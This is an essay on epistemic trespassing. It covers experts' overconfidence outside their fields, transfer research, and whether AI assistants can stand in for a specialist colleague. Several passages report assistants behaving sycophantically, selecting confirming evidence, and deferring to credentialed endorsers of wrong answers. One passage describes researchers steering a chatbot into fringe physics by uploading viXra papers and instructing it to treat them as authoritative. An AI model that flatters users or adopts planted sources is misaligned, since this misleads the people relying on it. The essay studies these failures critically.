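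Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed a century of disagreement about far transfer on researchers who compared unlike things. They proposed nine dimensions for classifying the experiments. Three describe what carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers look for, and how much the learner has to remember unprompted. The other six describe how much the new situation differs from the original one in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. They concluded that it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. So the claim that "critical thinking transfers" is too vague to defend anyone's judgment. For example, a cardiologist who reads a trial of a skin-cancer drug is working in a somewhat different subject, but with almost the same purpose and medium.

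In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Judd had explained this to only one of two groups, and at first the explanation made no difference. When he reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who understood the principle adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors because they had learned a correction that worked only at twelve inches. Judd published few figures, but later experimenters who repeated the test with air rifles also found a benefit, though a smaller one. Judd's boys could see their darts miss, but a physicist who forecasts the economy may wait years to learn she was wrong.

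Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Other students first read about a general who couldn't send his whole army to a fortress down one mined road, so he split it into small groups that arrived by different roads. About 30% of them solved the puzzle when nobody mentioned a connection, and about 75% when the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

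So nearly half of the students could use the story but didn't think to. An expert may likewise know a principle that would answer a question in another field but never notice that it applies. Missing the connection makes her less accurate than she could be, but it gives her no particular reason to feel confident.

Sam Wineburg's work with historians is more encouraging. In a study published in 1991, he asked eight historians and eight able high-school students to think aloud as they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. Several of the historians specialized in other subjects, such as medieval Europe or Asia, and some of them knew fewer facts about the Revolution than some of the students did. The historians still read the documents far better. They looked at who had written a document before reading it almost every time, while the students did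 so less than a third of the time. The medievalists and Asia specialists showed as deep an understanding as the Americanists.

These historians didn't specialize in the Revolution, but they were still applying their skills to a fairly similar subject. Wineburg also gave them the documents, which contained much of the evidence that someone reasoning outside their own field would lack. But much of the skill that transferred was a habit of asking where a claim comes from, which should make people more cautious in an unfamiliar field.

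Historians apply this habit better in some settings than in others. Wineburg and Sarah McGrew later asked ten historians to compare the websites of two American paediatricians' organizations, the main professional body and a small breakaway group. Only half of the historians judged the main body's site more reliable, compared with all ten professional fact checkers. The fact checkers left each site to find out who ran it, while the historians tended to stay on the page, where an official-sounding name and a tidy list of references could mislead them.

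### Overclaiming in one's own field

Overclaiming means claiming to know things one doesn't, including things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance, and then how well they knew each of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, such as "pre-rated stocks", were invented, so any claim to know them was overclaiming. People who rated their general knowledge of finance more highly also claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, whatever their actual level of knowledge.

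Participants might have been trying to impress the researchers, or might have assumed that an unfamiliar term was a real one written incorrectly. So in another experiment the team warned 49 people that some of the terms would be fictitious. Those who thought they knew a lot of biology still claimed more knowledge of fictitious terms such as "meta-toxins". To test whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, the team gave some people an easy quiz about American geography, others a hard quiz and others no quiz. The people who took the easy quiz felt more expert and claimed to recognize more nonexistent places than the other two groups.

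Commentators have read more into these experiments than they support. The British Psychological Society concluded that experts may struggle to notice when a subject is beyond them, and Business Insider made a similar point in the headline *The surprising danger of becoming an expert in your field*. But the participants were members of the public who rated themselves, so many of the "experts" were just people who thought they knew a lot. The invented terms also came from the field in which participants had rated themselves. One of the experiments gives some evidence against a spillover between fields. When Atir and colleagues asked people about several fields, those who believed they knew a lot about biology tended to overclaim in biology specifically.

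In a later paper, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, the same team (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that people who know a subject well are less likely to overclaim in it, while people who think they know it well are more likely to. According to a summary by the journal that published the work (OBHDP, 2024), this finding rests on a combined analysis of 17 studies, and the protection that expertise gives against overclaiming is modest. The two effects can work against each other in the same person, because experts usually also think of themselves as experts.

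This distinction suggests how trespassing might go wrong. When Pauling moved from chemistry to medicine, he no longer had the knowledge that would have protected him, but he may have still felt like an expert. How much he felt like one would depend on whether he considered himself an expert in chemistry or in science generally. The biology result suggests that people define their expertise fairly narrowly, at least when a researcher asks them to rate one field at a time.

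Real experts also have trouble seeing their own mistakes. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared experts and non-experts on questions in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But when they got a question wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who did. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, explains that experts were less overconfident overall because they got more answers right.

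If experts kept this habit in another field, where they get fewer answers right, they would be more overconfident there. In an invented example, an expert is 90% confident in her right answers and 80% confident in her wrong ones. In her own field she gets 80% of answers right, so her average confidence is 88% and she is overconfident by 8 points. In another field she gets only 40% right, but her average confidence falls only to 84%, so she is overconfident by 44 points. A layperson who also gets 40% right there, but is 75% confident in right answers and 70% confident in wrong ones, is overconfident by 32 points. Han and Dunning tested experts only in their own fields, so we don't know whether experts stay as certain of their wrong answers in other fields or lose that certainty when the questions stop looking familiar.

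Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016) came closer to comparing the two situations. They asked people to rate how well they could explain various things, write out full explanations, and then rate themselves again. A large drop in the second rating meant that the person had first overrated their ability. People with more education judged their ability accurately on topics that people mostly pick up from everyday life, but overrated it on topics related to what they had studied at university. Fisher and Keil think that graduates remember having understood a subject but don't realize how much of the detail they have since forgotten.

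So these graduates overrated themselves in their own field. A chemistry graduate may be realistic about how well she can explain a zip, but still be surprised by how little she can write about the reactions she once learned for an exam. This doesn't show that she would be realistic about monetary policy, since explaining a zip doesn't take specialist knowledge. But it counts against the idea that educated people think they can explain everything.

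### What happens to researchers who change subject

Scientists who move to a new subject leave a record that others can measure. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined about 26 million papers, as well as US patents, to find out how far authors had moved from their previous work and what happened to the impact of their research. For papers, they counted how often an author's earlier work cited each journal, and did the same for the new paper. They treated each set of counts as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per journal, and calculated:

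pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In this formula, a is the list for the earlier work, b is the list for the new paper, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the two lists share no journals. Suppose a researcher has always divided her citations equally between a physics journal and a chemistry journal, and then writes a paper that cites only the physics journal. The cosine is about 0.71, so her pivot is about 0.29. If the new paper cites only an economics journal, her pivot is 1.

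Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work and 2.2% of those furthest from it. This gap appeared across fields and career stages, for both solo authors and teams, and has grown over the past five decades.

Citations measure attention, however, and a paper can be correct but ignored. Readers in the new field may not know the author or may distrust a newcomer. An outside evaluator for The Unjournal (2025) suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. For instance, a paper that opens a new line of work might collect its citations later than one that continues an old one. The evaluator also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. A statistician who applies her usual method to medical data will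 cite new journals and get a high pivot score, even though her part of the work hasn't changed.

Another possibility is that researchers change subject when their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues addressed this by studying events that researchers didn't choose. Some scientists had to change direction because other people retracted papers they relied on, and the COVID-19 pandemic drew many others into a new subject. The penalty appeared in both cases, so failing researchers probably don't account for all of it. I expect missing expertise accounts for some.

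The pivot penalty doesn't measure how confident these researchers were. A scientist who expected her first paper in a new field to be weaker, and published it anyway, made no error of judgment. We also don't know whether AI will lead scientists to change fields more often. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports a study of 41 million papers in which James Evans and colleagues found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Scientists could still trespass more, since an established field can be new to the person entering it, but the finding suggests that scientists and office workers may respond to the tools differently.

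### Familiar words, different causes

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, proposes an explanation for why an expert might feel sure of herself outside her own field. An expert learns to recognize patterns quickly, and in her own field those patterns reliably indicate what is causing what. In another field, the same words and equations may have different causes behind them. Her sense of recognition is just as strong there, so nothing prompts her to stop and check. Thinking harder may not help, because she will still be using her own field's concepts.

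Mars expects the error to be worst when the fields share vocabulary, people want an answer at once, and feedback comes late or not at all. An example of shared vocabulary is "transmission", which means the spread of a pathogen between people to an epidemiologist and the spread of losses between firms to a financial analyst.

His main example is the physicists and mathematicians who built models for banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Traders price options with an equation that has the same form as the equation for heat flow. But traders, unlike particles, read the models and act on them. When many firms use similar risk models, a fall in prices can lead them all to sell at once, causing a crash that was improbable according to the models. High pay and years of profits reassured the modellers that they understood markets.

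The story is plausible, but it doesn't show that physics training was to blame. Many bankers, regulators and economists with no background in physics also missed the danger. Some of the modellers had worked in finance for a decade or more, so it is debatable whether they were still outsiders. Mars is right that novices would not have built such models, but that doesn't mean they would have judged the risks better.

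Mars presents the account as theory, with no new data, and some of the research he cites fits it poorly. He uses Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political and economic forecasts as evidence that experts become less reliable outside their field. But Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists forecast little better in their own areas than experts from other areas did, so they had little advantage to lose by leaving their field.

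The theory predicts that when familiar features hide different causes, experts from another field will do worse than people who know neither field. A test could give physicists, and equally able people with no physics training, two sets of questions about markets. In the first set, reasoning from physics would give the right answer. In the second, the wording would be just as familiar, but traders' reactions would make that answer wrong. If Mars is right, the physicists would do better than the others on the first set, worse on the second, and be highly confident on both. If they did worse on the second set but knew it, he would be right about accuracy but wrong about confidence.

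In 1998, Jennifer Wiley tested on a small scale whether knowledge can make people less accurate. She asked people to find a word that goes with three others, such as "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass", but "plate" makes a baseball fan think of "home". People who knew a lot about baseball solved fewer of these misleading puzzles than people who knew little. Knowledge can therefore make people less accurate, at least in word puzzles designed to mislead them. The study doesn't show whether this happens often between real fields, where problems may seldom combine familiar words and different causes so neatly.

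Experts could be overconfident outside their field even if Mars's prediction failed. A physicist might answer 50% of questions about markets correctly with 85% confidence, while novices answer 40% correctly with 45% confidence. She would be more accurate than the novices but worse calibrated. Someone who only wanted good answers would prefer hers, but would be wise to ignore how sure she sounds.

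### The Ballantyne and Dunning programme

Ballantyne and the psychologist David Dunning set out to study trespassing directly. Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists a grant of $220,651 for the work, which ran from 2017 to 2019. Ballantyne handled the philosophical questions and Dunning handled the experiments. Their project description, the University of Michigan's *Epistemic Trespassing in Public Discourse*, uses "trespassing" more broadly than Ballantyne's paper does. It includes members of the public who reject what specialists say, even those who aren't experts in anything.

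According to the description, the researchers expected three things to predict trespassing: a person's overall sense of being an expert; the facts and arguments they use to make sense of a topic, which may include misconceptions; and distrust of experts, in particular the suspicion that experts have hidden motives. Dunning also planned to challenge people's confidence in what they knew, and predicted that this would make them more willing to listen to specialists.

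Ballantyne and Dunning described an early result from a survey led by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen, a researcher in Dunning's lab, which quizzed people on how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim. Those who knew little about these limits were much more likely to dismiss scientists' conclusions about vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Many of them thought that scientists could say whatever they liked and use data just for show. If this misunderstanding is why people overrule specialists, trained scientists should be less likely than the public to do so, although Pauling's case shows that they still can. The survey didn't compare scientists from different fields, so it doesn't show how common cases like his are.

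The programme's philosophical work produced Ballantyne's paper. He and Dunning later edited a book, *Reason, Bias, and Inquiry* (2022), and wrote an article with Jared Celniker about the slogan "do your own research" (2024). The programme's experimental results are harder to find. Dunning's August 2025 publication list contains no experiment with "trespassing" in its title, although results may have appeared under other names. His work on overclaiming and on experts' mistakes deals with related questions, but it doesn't establish how experts behave outside their own field.

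An experiment Dunning and Carmen Sanchez published in 2018 may be the most useful for judging an expert who has just started reading about another field. Members of the public learned to diagnose invented diseases from patients' symptoms, with feedback after each case. At first, they were fairly realistic about how often they were right, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy because they had built theories on very little evidence. A physicist's training might keep her from drawing conclusions so early, or it might help her build a more elaborate theory from the same few cases.

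## Whether an assistant can supply the missing expertise

A physicist who has read a little economics could ask an economist to look at her theory before she believes it. Ballantyne suggests that perhaps nobody should trespass alone, and he compares working with a specialist to having a right of way across someone else's land. If a colleague from the other field tests the trespasser's answer and tells her it sounds right, her view becomes more reasonable, even though she still has no direct knowledge of the field.

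Most people can find an AI assistant more easily than an economist. To justify their reasoning about economics as an economist colleague could, the assistant would have to do what makes that colleague useful. Ballantyne imagines the colleague as a representative source of her field's evidence, skills and potential criticism. An assistant would therefore need to supply the field's knowledge and object when the outsider is wrong. The outsider would also need some way to tell whether the assistant is right, which Ballantyne admits is a problem even with human colleagues.

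### Does it know the field?

Models of late 2026 have solved famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer can check, so the strongest clearly have specialist skill in some fields. A more ordinary use of expertise is finding what is wrong with a research paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on papers about microbes and cancer. The models' long answers covered most of the key points made by three experts, although GPT-5, one of the models in the test, did the scoring. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of them, but it found three others that the human had missed. Current models are stronger than GPT-5, so an outsider can now get a useful second reading of a paper from an assistant.

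Assistants also do well on settled science. Collins and colleagues asked the standard ChatGPT 5.1 eleven questions about gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Two physicists marked the answers, and every mark was between 6 and 10 out of 10.

The same team got worse results when the question contained a mistake. They asked several models to write a paper announcing that LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a 1,000-solar-mass black hole spiralling together with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that the waves from such a heavy system would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Collins and colleagues concede that devising this prompt took quite a bit of expertise, and newer models may do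 better. But outsiders are more likely than specialists to ask a question with a false premise by accident, and an assistant that answers without pointing out the mistake would be little help to them.

Assistants' mistakes can also be hard for an outsider to notice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers, and all ten reported some kind of incorrect answer. An answer might get the general idea right but a value or technical term wrong. Five of the experts worried that plausible mistakes would mislead non-experts.

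### Does it criticize or agree?

An economist who hears a physicist's theory of inflation may tell her that somebody tried it decades ago and it failed. Assistants, however, are known to tend towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines how this affects a user who reasons perfectly well. In its experiment, people looked for the rule behind some numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot behaved just like one the researchers had instructed to provide confirming evidence.

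The paper argues mathematically that the user takes the chatbot's examples to come from the world, when they come from her own hypothesis. Suppose the true rule is "even numbers" but the user suspects "multiples of four", and she thinks the two rules equally likely. She asks for examples, and the chatbot gives her 8, 20 and 36. Only half of all even numbers are multiples of four, so if she assumes the chatbot picked at random from numbers that fit the true rule, each example is twice as likely under her rule as under the other. Three examples multiply the odds by eight, and she becomes 89% confident in a false rule.

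All three numbers fit the true rule, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer. A chemist who asks an assistant for evidence that vitamin C cures colds could likewise receive a list of real studies and become more confident than the whole literature would justify. In the paper's words, agreement can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt". People who instead saw random numbers that fitted the true rule had to confront examples that violated their expectations.

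Other experiments have had mixed results on how much sycophancy matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 1,604 people in two studies of personal disputes, and those who received affirming replies felt more strongly that they were in the right. But people may react differently when the subject is economics rather than their own behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with an AI system whose persona was objective, ordinary or sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between personas.

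These results can both be right. A persona mainly changes how an assistant responds to the user, while the number experiment was about which evidence it selects. A blunt assistant can still choose examples that fit the user's guess. Or people may become more confident after discussing almost anything with an assistant. Either way, asking an assistant to be less flattering may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. Users also may not want a less flattering assistant, since they rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47.

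Experts who mention their credentials may also mislead the assistant. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) gave models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, along with an answer that someone of a stated rank had endorsed. Endorsements from higher-ranked people moved the models' answers more. When a senior person endorsed a wrong answer, the models switched to it more often and became more confident in the error. Models that reason step by step before answering were about as susceptible as the others. The endorsers all had credentials in the field of the question, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would defer to a physicist about medicine. If models do defer in such cases, an expert's standing in one field would mislead them about another, much as Pauling's misled the public.

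### Can the outsider tell when it is wrong?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert herself. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. An outsider has to rely on similar evidence when an assistant disagrees with a specialist, or when she has only the assistant and must decide how much to trust it.

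Arguments are of limited help to a novice deciding which expert to trust. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell too. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802 when one of them asked in March 2023. Anyone could find that mistake by checking an encyclopedia. But much of a specialist's argument is esoteric, so a novice has to judge by how well each expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick and smooth replies, but treats them as a much weaker sign because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without superior expertise.

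Assistants reply quickly and fluently whether they are right or wrong, so speed and fluency are nearly useless for judging their answers. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies we use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

Signs of bias are often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company behind an assistant seldom has a stake in which theory of inflation is true, but it does have an interest in pleasing its users, which gives them a reason to discount the assistant's praise.

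A user might also ask a second assistant. Goldman shows that a second opinion isn't always extra evidence. Suppose that X believes a claim and Y agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false).

A guru's devoted follower fails this test because he would agree with the guru no matter what the guru believed. Even if the guru is usually right, the follower's agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of a thousand more followers like him.

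Two assistants are more independent than that, but they have probably learned from much of the same text. In the experiment on cancer papers, the models tended to list similar limitations, while the experts listed different and complementary ones. So approval from three assistants gives an outsider some extra evidence for her theory, but probably less than approval from three independent specialists would.

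Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice today can't judge a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it was correct. A novice who sees many of someone's predictions like this come true can infer that the person has expertise, without understanding any astronomy.

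Levy is less hopeful. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, he points out that a driver whose new brake pads work well can conclude that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, an outsider can see that an assistant's statistical program runs and produces a graph, but may be unable to tell whether it used the right test.

Assistants do have one advantage over human experts here. Researchers can give an assistant thousands of questions with known answers and publish the score, while few economists have taken such a test. An outsider can learn from the score how often the assistant is right, even if she can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

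### What an outsider's check is worth

Many people read an assistant's answer carefully, find that it makes sense, and feel surer of it. Their confidence should rise only to the extent that they are more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones.

In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. An expert and an outsider each read all the answers, and each rejects 10% of the right ones. The expert rejects 70% of the wrong answers, and the outsider rejects 10%.

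| | Expert | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 18 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 92% | 80% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 36% | 80% |

Answers that pass the expert's check are right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for answers that pass the outsider's check and 80% for answers that nobody has checked. The outsider accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so her approval is no better evidence than that of the guru's follower.

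In general, if the assistant is right with probability a, and the reader rejects a share f of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c)].

When c equals f, the result is a. When c is smaller than f, checking lowers the accuracy of the accepted answers. If an outsider caught only 5% of the errors, 79% of the answers they accepted would be right.

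The outsider in the table would be justified in having 80% confidence in the answers she accepts. If she said 95% because "I checked it", she would be overconfident by 15 points. To justify 95% confidence by checking, she would have to catch about 81% of the assistant's errors, a larger share than the expert catches.

Real experts may do worse than the expert in this example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the deliberate errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. With those rates and an assistant that is right 80% of the time, an answer the expert accepts would be right about 87% of the time. The 10% catch rate for outsiders is invented, and a real outsider might do better by noticing a contradiction or an arithmetic error. But she would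 need to know her own catch rate to say how much confidence her check justified.

### The case for deferring

Someone outside a field who can't usefully check an assistant's answer can still be 97% confident in it if the assistant is right 97% of the time on questions like hers. This is the strongest argument that an assistant can supply the missing expertise, and it gets stronger as assistants improve.

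*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a version of this argument that philosophers first developed for human authorities. If a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often if you use its judgment instead of your own. Mixing the two risks making you less accurate. The outsider in the table rejected ten answers, eight of which were right. If she would get 40% of such questions right alone, replacing those ten answers with her own would give her 4 right instead of 8, and her total number of correct answers would fall from 80 to 76.

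Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. We trust thermometers because they reliably track temperature. This is a reply to the objection that an assistant can't be an authority because it doesn't understand anything. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

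Ballantyne could accept much of this. He says novices can sometimes reliably accept a field's answers by trusting experts, and under his principle only people who have no defence should be less confident. An assistant's good track record looks like such a defence. If the physicist believes an answer only because assistants have proved reliable on such questions, she isn't claiming that her own training qualifies her to judge.

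An outsider may not know which accuracy rate applies to her question. An assistant that gets 90% of medical questions right might get 99% right on three quarters of them and 63% on the rest. A doctor may recognize a question as one of the difficult ones, but an outsider often can't, so she may be 90% confident when she should be 63% confident. Her average confidence across all the questions would still match her accuracy, but if she mostly asks difficult ones, she will be badly overconfident.

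Lange therefore rejects complete deference. He thinks people should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

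Outsiders can follow some of this advice. They can notice when a specialist disagrees with the assistant. They may also have evidence that the assistant lacks, as Conyngham did about which drugs his dog was taking, but they need to realize that it matters. And they may be unable to tell whether the system has proved reliable on a particular kind of question unless someone has tested it on such questions and published the results.

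### Objections about how assistants work

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a good track record does not address the main problem. On their account, a language model produces likely continuations of a text and cannot test whether its claims are true. A search engine gave people several documents to compare, while an assistant gives them one finished answer. They use "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and say it persists "even when systems are factually accurate".

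Their description of the models goes too far. They say that language models lack metacognition entirely, but models' confidence signals do better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on factual questions. They also say that models lack genuine reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with new proofs of difficult theorems. Even if they were right about what happens inside a model, the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how it was produced.

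If Epistemia can occur when every answer is correct, it isn't the same as overconfidence. Someone who is 95% confident in answers that are right 95% of the time is well calibrated, however little thought she gave them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues might reply that she has avoided judging the answers herself and will be helpless when they stop being reliable. That is a good reason to worry about her, but it doesn't show that she is overconfident now.

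Collins and colleagues have a different objection. Scientists learn what to read and what to ignore largely by spending time with other experts in person. Language models have no such experience, and depend instead on the mainstream's dominance of technical writing online. The main example in Collins and Thorne's *Large language models and scientific discourse* is a 2014 study in which scientists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper about gravitational waves.

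To show how fragile this is, Collins and colleagues made two fringe versions of ChatGPT 5.1. For each, they uploaded ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative physics, and told the model to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the model needed no retraining. The physicists who had scored the standard version 6 to 10 scored the fringe versions 0 to 2. The authors who weren't physicists couldn't tell the fringe versions from the standard one without help.

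This is strong evidence that outsiders can't identify a bad source by reading its answers. It is weaker evidence against ordinary assistants, because the fringe versions were deliberately sabotaged. The standard version did well on the same questions without any contact with physicists.

The objection is more convincing where experts disagree or haven't written down what they know. For example, nutrition specialists who stopped trusting a method of measuring diet may have said so only at conferences, and an assistant might keep recommending it. Hybridized questions are often contentious, so trespassers may need this kind of knowledge more than people who ask about settled science. An assistant that scores well on textbook questions may therefore be a poor substitute for a colleague on the questions where experts are tempted to trespass.

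### Having an answer and understanding it

Even a reliable answer doesn't give an outsider everything an expert has. Goldman distinguishes an expert's reasons for a conclusion from a novice's reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons. An economist might believe that a tax will reduce employment because of what happened when other countries tried it. A physicist might believe the same thing because an assistant gave that answer and is usually right about taxes. They could be equally confident, and both could be justified.

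Suppose a second economist then objects that the other countries were in recession at the time. The first economist can judge whether this matters, but the physicist can only ask the assistant again or report that the assistant disagrees. Lange gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features it relied on, and then stops using her own medical reasoning. He calls the result "epistemic dependence without epistemic understanding".

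Understanding also matters when circumstances change. The physicist who fitted a curve to an epidemic might ask an assistant for the chance that infections will peak within a fortnight. If the answer is 50% and the assistant's past forecasts have been accurate, she can reasonably believe it. A week later, the health service stops testing people with mild symptoms. An epidemiologist would see that reported cases may now fall even if infections don't. The physicist could ask the assistant for a new forecast, but only if it occurred to her that the change in testing mattered. Otherwise she would see reported cases falling and conclude that the peak had passed.

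A human colleague who tells an outsider "that sounds right to me" gives her a reason to believe her answer, but little to defend it with. An assistant will also write out the evidence, the objections and the replies to them. The outsider can then repeat an expert's reasons without being able to judge whether they are good. Her listeners may think she has weighed the evidence, and she may come to think so too.

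She could instead use the assistant to learn. If she reads the studies it recommends and works through the objections, she may eventually gain enough of the field's evidence and skill to stop being an outsider, as Al Mele did with the science of free will. Until then, she should be about as confident in the assistant's answer as its record on similar questions warrants, but much less confident in her own ability to defend it or to tell when it no longer applies.

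## Fluent explanations and the feeling of understanding

A physicist who asks an assistant why a payroll tax might reduce employment will usually get an explanation she can follow on first reading. She may then feel that she understands the tax, but much of that feeling could come from the writing, since a well-written explanation is easy to follow even when it is wrong.

### How ease becomes confidence

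Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for the feeling of how easy or hard a piece of mental work is. In the physicist's case, ease could turn into confidence in four steps:

1. The explanation uses familiar words, and each sentence leads naturally to the next.
2. She feels the ease but doesn't notice where it comes from.
3. She takes it as a sign that the explanation is true, or that she understands it.
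4. Nothing jars, so she doesn't stop to check.

The third step could lead her to believe a false claim about the tax, or to believe a true one and overestimate how well she understands it.

Relying on ease of processing is often sensible. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, report that when people find material hard to process, they typically expect to remember less of it, and they do. Readers could also once learn something about a writer from polished prose because, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out, it took education and editing to produce, whereas AI systems now produce it with almost no effort. The paper calls the result a "Fluency Trap". In its experiment, readers with no information about where a text came from gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant, so readers may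 not have actually favored the false text, but they showed no sign of preferring the true text.

Whether this makes readers overconfident depends on how often the fluent explanations are right. Suppose a reader has learned from experience that 90% of fluent explanations are correct. If she starts using an assistant that is right 75% of the time and stays 90% confident in its explanations, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If the assistant is right 97% of the time, she is underconfident by 7 points.

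Ease of reading can affect how people judge a text even when the words stay the same. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) varied how fast AI-written text appeared on the screen. People found a medium speed of 600 words a minute the most comfortable to read and rated the text's quality highest at that speed. The speed at which text appears doesn't indicate how good it is or whether it is true.

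Assistants' writing is not always easy to read, however. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that articles by language models were harder to read than articles by people and expressed slightly less certainty. An outsider can ask for a simpler version, but rewriting may remove some of the caution. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had AI systems pass scientific text along a chain, and the hedged passages became more assertive. Readers rated the final version's level of confidence as more appropriate than the original's (4.74 compared with 3.72). The text had been through about a hundred rounds, far more than most text goes through, and the paper suggests that the effect on readers' decisions may be smaller than the effect on credibility.

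### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand the way things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Fisher and Keil later adapted the 2002 method to test graduates on their degree subjects.

Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote step-by-step explanations, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate of the effect as 0.49 standard deviations, which is moderate. People overrated themselves less on facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking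 pasta. Other researchers have found this illusion of understanding in children, and in adults' understanding of government policies.

One explanation is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. If a researcher asks whether they understand the speaker, they may answer the easier question of whether they can use it. The physicist could likewise feel that she understands the tax after learning that it makes workers more expensive, so firms hire fewer of them. She might still not know when employers would cut wages instead.

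The fall in ratings doesn't show exactly how wrong people were initially, because it compares one self-rating with another. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People can therefore lower their rating for zips without discovering gaps in their account of how a zip works. Trying to explain anything may remind them how hard explaining is.

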